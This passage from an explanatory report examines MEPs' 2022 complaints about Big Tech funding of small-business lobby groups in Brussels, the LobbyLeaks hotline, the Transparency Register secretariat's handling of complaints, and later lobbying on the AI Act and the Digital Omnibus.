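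Timing also limited the complaints, because a complaint has to reach the secretariat within a year of the alleged breach. This ruled out most of what happened before mid-October 2021, including Allied for Startups' busy year in 2020. Organisations already on the register when the new agreement took effect in July 2021 had six months to make their entries comply. An entry that remained incomplete after that might count as a continuing breach, but this is not explicit in the agreement.

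### From funder to lawmaker

The Coalition for Digital Ads was within the time limit. Its February 2022 letter shows how information about the funding could fail to reach a lawmaker.

A lawmaker who looked up SME Connect could find that Google, Meta and Amazon supported it. SME Connect's register entry also listed all three by June 2025, according to *MEP-led lobby organisations* (Kergueno, 2025), an article for the anti-corruption group Transparency International EU.

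SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance* says that SME Connect set up the coalition, while other accounts credit its members and partners. The letter mentioned SME Connect, so this link was also visible. But the letter didn't name the companies, so it didn't show a lawmaker their connection to the coalition.

Kergueno reports that SME Connect says it has no coordinated positions on any legislation. By that account, the companies funded an association that took no position, while a coalition linked to it took one that suited them. This is good evidence of a lack of openness towards the letter's recipients, but it is not evidence that Google or Meta wrote the letter or paid for it specifically.

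Gorwa and colleagues suggest why companies might want this distance. When a law attracts a lot of public attention, an industry's involvement alone can discredit a proposal. American platforms may also have less influence over European governments than local firms do, because they contribute less to local economies and employment. A letter from European small businesses avoids both problems if its readers believe it is independent.

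### Did small firms mean what they said?

An association that writes to MEPs on behalf of a shop owner may have to disclose that Google helps to fund it, even if the owner sincerely wants to keep targeted ads. If the association hides that funding, this does not prove that the owner's opinion is false.

Some startups had their own reasons to agree with Google. In one of the testimonials that Allied for Startups published, Csongor Bias argued that new companies use targeted ads to test ideas as well as to find customers.

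Whether a group had enough small firms behind it to speak for them is a separate question. According to LobbyFacts' copy of the Connected Commerce Council's register entry, the European members that the council described as small businesses were all individuals. They lived in 13 EU countries and the United Kingdom and described themselves as entrepreneurs or owners, and the council also counted an unstated number of "supporters". In 2023, the year after Google's sponsorship ended, the council had no active members in the EU. The members may have been sincere, but this is hard to reconcile with an independent movement of small firms.

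In an interview for DataEthics.eu's *Big Tech’s Soft Power To Be Investigated in Brussels*, Schaldemose said of the work on the DSA, "Sometimes we wondered who the different organisations were." She added that their views were very close to those of the tech giants. She was one of the three complainants, so this is not independent evidence, but she had led the negotiations and was in a good position to notice.

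She also worried that a large company could join or fund an existing association and keep smaller members' inconvenient opinions out of the association's common position. A register entry cannot reveal this, because even if the association fully discloses the company's membership, MEPs will never hear what the smaller members would otherwise have said.

### The penalty Tang wanted

Tang and his colleagues wanted all eight organisations to lose their access to the Parliament if the secretariat upheld the complaints. Techzine describes the demand more broadly, as a ban on entering any EU institution to meet policymakers.

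The secretariat could bar lobbyists from buildings only by removing their organisation from the register. For a serious breach, it could also publish the decision and keep the organisation off the register for up to two years. But an organisation found in breach could stay on the register if it corrected the problem after being told to, or if the secretariat decided that a warning was enough. The MEPs might therefore not get the penalty they wanted even if the secretariat agreed that the code had been broken.

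The complaints came too late to change the DSA or the DMA. According to L'Indipendente, the MEPs were thinking of upcoming laws, above all the AI Act and the rules on fighting child sexual abuse material online without giving up privacy.

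## The hotline, the outcome of the complaints and the AI Act, 2023 to 2026

Tang wanted lawmakers to hear about disguised lobbying while they could still change the text of a law. On 2 February 2023, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl opened LobbyLeaks, a website where people in the EU institutions could report suspicious lobbying by Big Tech. *Lobbyleaks*, a blog post by the German hosting company centron, credits the idea to Tang, René Repasi and Christel Schaldemose, the three MEPs who had filed the complaints. Corporate Europe Observatory's launch statement, *LobbyLeaks, new hotline to expose shady Big Tech lobbying, is launched*, is vaguer and describes the complaints as the inspiration.

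### How the hotline worked

Mangin reports in *Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl launch a website to gather information* that MEPs from the Social Democrats, Renew Europe, the Greens and The Left backed the site. Members of the same four groups had started the Tracking-free Ads Coalition two years earlier, and the European People's Party was absent from both.

The site asked for reports of lobbyists who hid their employer or client, of social media messages that did not make clear that a lobbyist had sent them, and of ads aimed at lawmakers personally. Silicon Republic also gives the example of lobbyists who falsely claim to work for an umbrella organisation of SMEs, which is close to what Tang had alleged in October.

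Tips were anonymous and encrypted, and only the two campaign groups received them. The groups promised to investigate them, look for patterns and use the results in their research or in complaints to the register's secretariat. They also wanted to hear about tactics that no rule covered, hoping to get stricter rules.

Anonymity mattered because the EU Transparency Register does not accept anonymous complaints, although it keeps complainants' names from the public. An MEP's assistant who had to keep dealing with a lobbyist could tip off LobbyControl and let it complain under its own name. LobbyControl would still have had to provide evidence and meet the one-year deadline.

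The two groups were campaigning against the companies they asked people to report. At the launch, Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory called Big Tech's business model "toxic". The tips may still be true, but outsiders cannot check an anonymous report or see how the groups decide which ones to pursue. Because the hotline covers only Big Tech, it also cannot show whether these companies hide behind other organisations more often than, say, banks or publishers do.

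LobbyLeaks has no known published results, neither a count of tips nor a case that began with one. Confidentiality may be part of the reason, since the groups could have used a tip without mentioning it. But their best-known later success, the complaint about Amazon's lobbying budget, needed no inside source because the figures that supported it were in the register. There is no evidence so far that the hotline gave lawmakers the early warning Tang had hoped for.

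Tang used the launch to attack "wolves in sheep's clothing" and called manipulation by shady lobbying a threat to democracy. He also demanded that the institutions take groups that misrepresent themselves off the register and give its secretariat more staff. The first demand needed no new rule, since the secretariat could already remove organisations that broke the code of conduct. The secretariat gained only one full-time post in 2023, bringing the total to eleven, according to the Transparency Register Management Board's *Rapport annuel sur la tenue du registre de transparence 2023*. At the end of that year, 12,469 organisations were registered, more than 1,100 for each post.

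### What became of the nine complaints

The complaints were still undecided in February 2023, almost four months after the MEPs filed them. No decision on any of the nine appears to be public, so the secretariat's yearly totals are the only evidence of their outcome.

At the end of 2022 the secretariat was still investigating 11 of that year's complaints. In 2023 it closed ten cases left over from 2022, after the organisations updated their entries or gave satisfactory explanations. One more investigation ended with the organisation's removal from the register.

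Tang's nine complaints were probably among those 11, because he and his colleagues lodged them in October and they were still open in February. If so, at least eight ended with an update or an explanation, and at most one with a removal. This is an inference from the totals, because the Transparency Register Management Board does not name the organisations. The secretariat may also have counted the nine complaints differently from the MEPs.

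In 2022 registrants resolved the complaints about inaccurate entries within 20 working days. A case from mid-October was still open in February, which is a small clue that the secretariat did not regard it as a simple mistake in a form.

Even so, it imposed no formal sanctions in 2022 or 2023 (removal from the register does not count as one). Navarro, Krušinskaitė and Thiel (2025), officials from the three institutions that run the register, explain in their November presentation *Transparency in European Public Affairs* that the secretariat can add further measures after removing an organisation for breaching the code. They also say that it decides by consensus. Since its staff come from all three institutions, any one institution can presumably hold up a severe decision.

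Outsiders can learn little from a closed case about who was right, because an organisation that corrected a serious omission appears in the same total as one that had done nothing wrong and could explain itself. Neither Tang nor Google and the others can use these figures to prove whether the organisations followed the rules.

New complaints fell from 65 in 2022 to 35 in 2023, and the secretariat rejected 22 of the 35 because they were unrelated to the register or did not meet its formal requirements. Some of the 13 it accepted resembled Tang's, alleging that registrants had not named their clients or members, or that the declarations of clients and intermediaries did not match. By the end of the year the secretariat had closed ten of the 13, again after the registrants cooperated.

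### The Ombudsman's finding

A different case shows most clearly how the secretariat investigated such complaints. In July 2022 the consumer federation BEUC complained about a consultancy and an association that campaigned against Nutri-Score, a nutrition label for food packaging. The same person had founded and was running both. BEUC suspected that the consultancy was using the association to defend clients in the food industry. In *The Transparency Register*, BEUC objected to "vested interests" hiding behind "an obscure messenger".

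The association told the secretariat that it had no budget, members or affiliates and that its founder ran it without pay. But it also said that other entities occasionally gave it "assistance", and it referred to the people and organisations that had signed its manifesto. The secretariat did not ask who had helped or how. It judged the manifesto irrelevant and closed both cases after small changes to the entries.

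BEUC took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the EU's administration. In February 2024 the Ombudsman, Emily O'Reilly, found maladministration. She wrote in her *Decision on how the Secretariat of the EU Transparency Register handled complaints* that the association's answers should have led the secretariat to investigate further. She also rejected the secretariat's view that having the same person run two organisations is not enough to make them affiliated. In her view, registrants should disclose any "clear and relevant relationship" with another entity. O'Reilly did not ask for a new investigation because the association had by then left the register. She suggested, among other things, that the secretariat check doubtful answers against independent sources and clarify its guidance on affiliation.

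O'Reilly's criticism of the secretariat's questioning is relevant to Tang's complaints. He too had accused organisations of concealing whose interests they served, and the same small staff handled his complaints under the same rules at about the same time. If the secretariat accepted the companies' denials as readily as the association's answers, its reference to "satisfactory explanations" means little. Whether it did is unknown, because O'Reilly examined only BEUC's two complaints.

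The dispute about affiliation matters less here because Google's support for SME Connect was a link between organisations. The secretariat's narrow definition covered such links, including a company's membership of an association, but not links through an individual.

The Transparency Register Secretariat replied on 24 September, according to the European Ombudsman (2024), and accepted only part of the criticism. In its *Note on the concrete actions taken by the Secretariat*, it said it already carried out thorough investigations, asking registrants for statutes and correspondence and comparing them with public records such as Belgium's company databases. It did not explain why it had left the association's "assistance" unexamined. It accepted the criticism about affiliation and revised its guidelines and registration form. It also promised to tell complainants clearly which parts of a complaint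 it has no power to investigate.

### The auditors and the secretariat's workload

The European Court of Auditors, which checks how the EU institutions spend money and manage their work, published its own report on the register in April 2024. The report's title calls the information in the register "useful but limited". The report focused on 2019 to 2022, according to CDE Almería's *Lobbying lawmakers EU audit reveals transparency blind spots*. The Brussels Times' *Auditors slam EU’s untransparent transparency register* summarised the result as showing that lobbying could still go unnoticed.

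The auditors found that the secretariat had no rules of procedure for dividing work among the three institutions' staff or for handing over cases, according to extracts published by AALEP, an association of EU lobbyists. They also noted that it checked entries when an organisation applied, after a complaint, or ad hoc. An organisation that registered with a plausible entry could therefore go unexamined for years if nobody complained. The auditors also recommended that the institutions disclose unscheduled meetings at which lobbying takes place.

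The EU Transparency Register's *Documents* page lists rules of procedure published on 25 August 2026, more than two years after the audit. The secretariat's checks have also changed, but the changes do not help much with front groups, organisations that look independent while promoting the interests of an undisclosed funder.

| Year | New applications | Checks of existing entries |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2,976 | 4,238 |
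| 2023 | 3,404 | 4,301 |
| 2024 | 3,536 | 4,441 |
| 2025, to mid-November | over 6,000 | over 1,800 |

The figures for 2024 and 2025 come from Navarro and colleagues. Applications probably rose because more officials are now barred from meeting unregistered lobbyists. The Commission has extended that rule to all its managers, and the Parliament applied it to its managers in May 2025. The rule brings more organisations onto the register, but it appears to have left staff less time for those already on it. SME Connect and Allied for Startups were both registered when Tang complained about them, so a check on new applicants would not have caught them.

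The Parliament also tightened its own rules in 2023, after a corruption scandal involving Qatar. Organisations must now be registered to speak at or help organise events on its premises, and rapporteurs must attach to their drafts a list of those who gave them input. MEPs declared 20,301 meetings for 2023, up from 12,040 for 2022. But MEPs may still meet unregistered lobbyists, and the published record of a meeting shows which organisation attended but not who funds it.

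Stricter enforcement would also cause disputes. MCC Brussels, a Hungarian-backed think tank, has protested against a decision by the secretariat and demanded an inquiry into whether opposition to its political positions influenced that decision. It also wants to see the secretariat's correspondence about the case with campaign groups and MEPs. Publishing decisions with full reasons would make it easier to test both this suspicion and Tang's.

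### Amazon's badges and Allied for Startups' budget

In February 2024 the Parliament withdrew 14 long-term access badges from Amazon at the request of its employment committee. Tang had wanted this penalty, but the Parliament imposed it because Amazon had repeatedly refused to take part in hearings about working conditions in its warehouses, according to the European Parliament's *14 long-term access badges for representatives of Amazon revoked*.

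Amazon called the decision "very disappointing" and said it had repeatedly offered to talk to the committee, according to the BBC's *European parliament revokes Amazon lobbyist passes*. It told Computer Weekly that the warehouse visits proposed for December 2023 fell in its busiest season, and that it did not attend a session in January because the event was "clearly one-sided".

The Parliament acted under its own rules of procedure and did not have to wait for the secretariat to find a breach of the code. MEPs can therefore punish a company faster than through complaints like Tang's, at least when the company publicly refuses to appear before them. But the punishment was mild, since Amazon's lobbyists could still enter the buildings if someone signed them in, and they kept meeting MEPs.

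Allied for Startups corrected its declared budget in 2025 after a complaint about money, as Amazon had done earlier. A complainant can compare a declared budget with consultants' fees or other published costs, and the organisation then has to explain any difference. No similar calculation can show whether an association really speaks for small firms. This may be why complaints about budgets have led to visible corrections and Tang's complaints have not.

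### The AI Act

The AI Act was one of the upcoming laws the MEPs had in mind when they complained in 2022. Negotiators agreed on its main points in December 2023, while Tang was still in the Parliament. There is no known public statement by him about lobbying on the AI Act, and his criticism of the campaigns on the DSA and the DMA does not establish his view of that lobbying.

Corporate Europe Observatory's figures, the best known on AI lobbying from that period, show that 66% of MEPs' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry, as were 86% of those held by senior Commission officials. Earlier, business had accounted for about three-quarters of high-level Commission meetings on the DSA, the DMA and related questions. The two counts cover different subjects and periods, so they do not establish a trend, but in both cases companies had far more access to the Commission than their critics did.

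"Industry" is a much wider category than Big Tech. It can include European AI developers and companies that only buy AI systems, and these buyers may want the law to place more duties on developers. The figure for MEPs also depends on what they chose to publish, because only some MEPs had to disclose meetings before November 2023.

These percentages also do not measure the hidden lobbying Tang had complained about. Industry's share includes companies that meet a commissioner under their own names, but a group that conceals its corporate funding might be counted as a civil society organisation, which would make industry's share look smaller than it is.

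### The Digital Omnibus

On 19 November 2025, more than a year after Tang had left the Parliament, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to several of the EU's digital laws. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the part on the AI Act took effect on 27 July and postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Critics see the package as a concession to technology companies, whose declared lobbying budgets had just reached a new high. The Commission presented it as simplification. Businesses must follow data protection, cybersecurity and other laws whose requirements partly overlap, and small firms without legal departments find this hardest. There was also a practical argument for the delay to the AI Act, because the technical standards companies would use to comply were not ready. These reasons are serious regardless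 of Google's lobbying, but they leave open whether each change is needed and whether the largest companies gain more from it than small ones.

One dispute concerned tracking ads, the subject Tang had started with. The Commission's Omnibus proposal included an automatic browser signal to replace cookie banners, so that people could state their choice once instead of on every website. The Council deleted the signal from its position of 18 June 2026 after intense lobbying in which Google played a central role, according to PPC Land's *EU Council drops cookie signal after Google lobbying* (2026). People who shared Tang's views on advertising therefore had reason to defend this part of the Omnibus against the lobbyists.

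When the Dutch public broadcaster made it easy to refuse advertising cookies, nine in ten visitors refused. A browser signal could have a similar effect across the web, which privacy campaigners want and websites that depend on tracking ads fear.

PPC Land's account shows that Google lobbied against the signal and that the Council then removed it. It is weaker evidence that the lobbying caused the removal, because national governments may have shared the websites' concerns. The accusation also differs from Tang's in 2022 because it concerns Google's own influence rather than a group claiming to speak for small firms. When the Council adopted its position, the Parliament had not yet adopted one and could still try to restore the signal.
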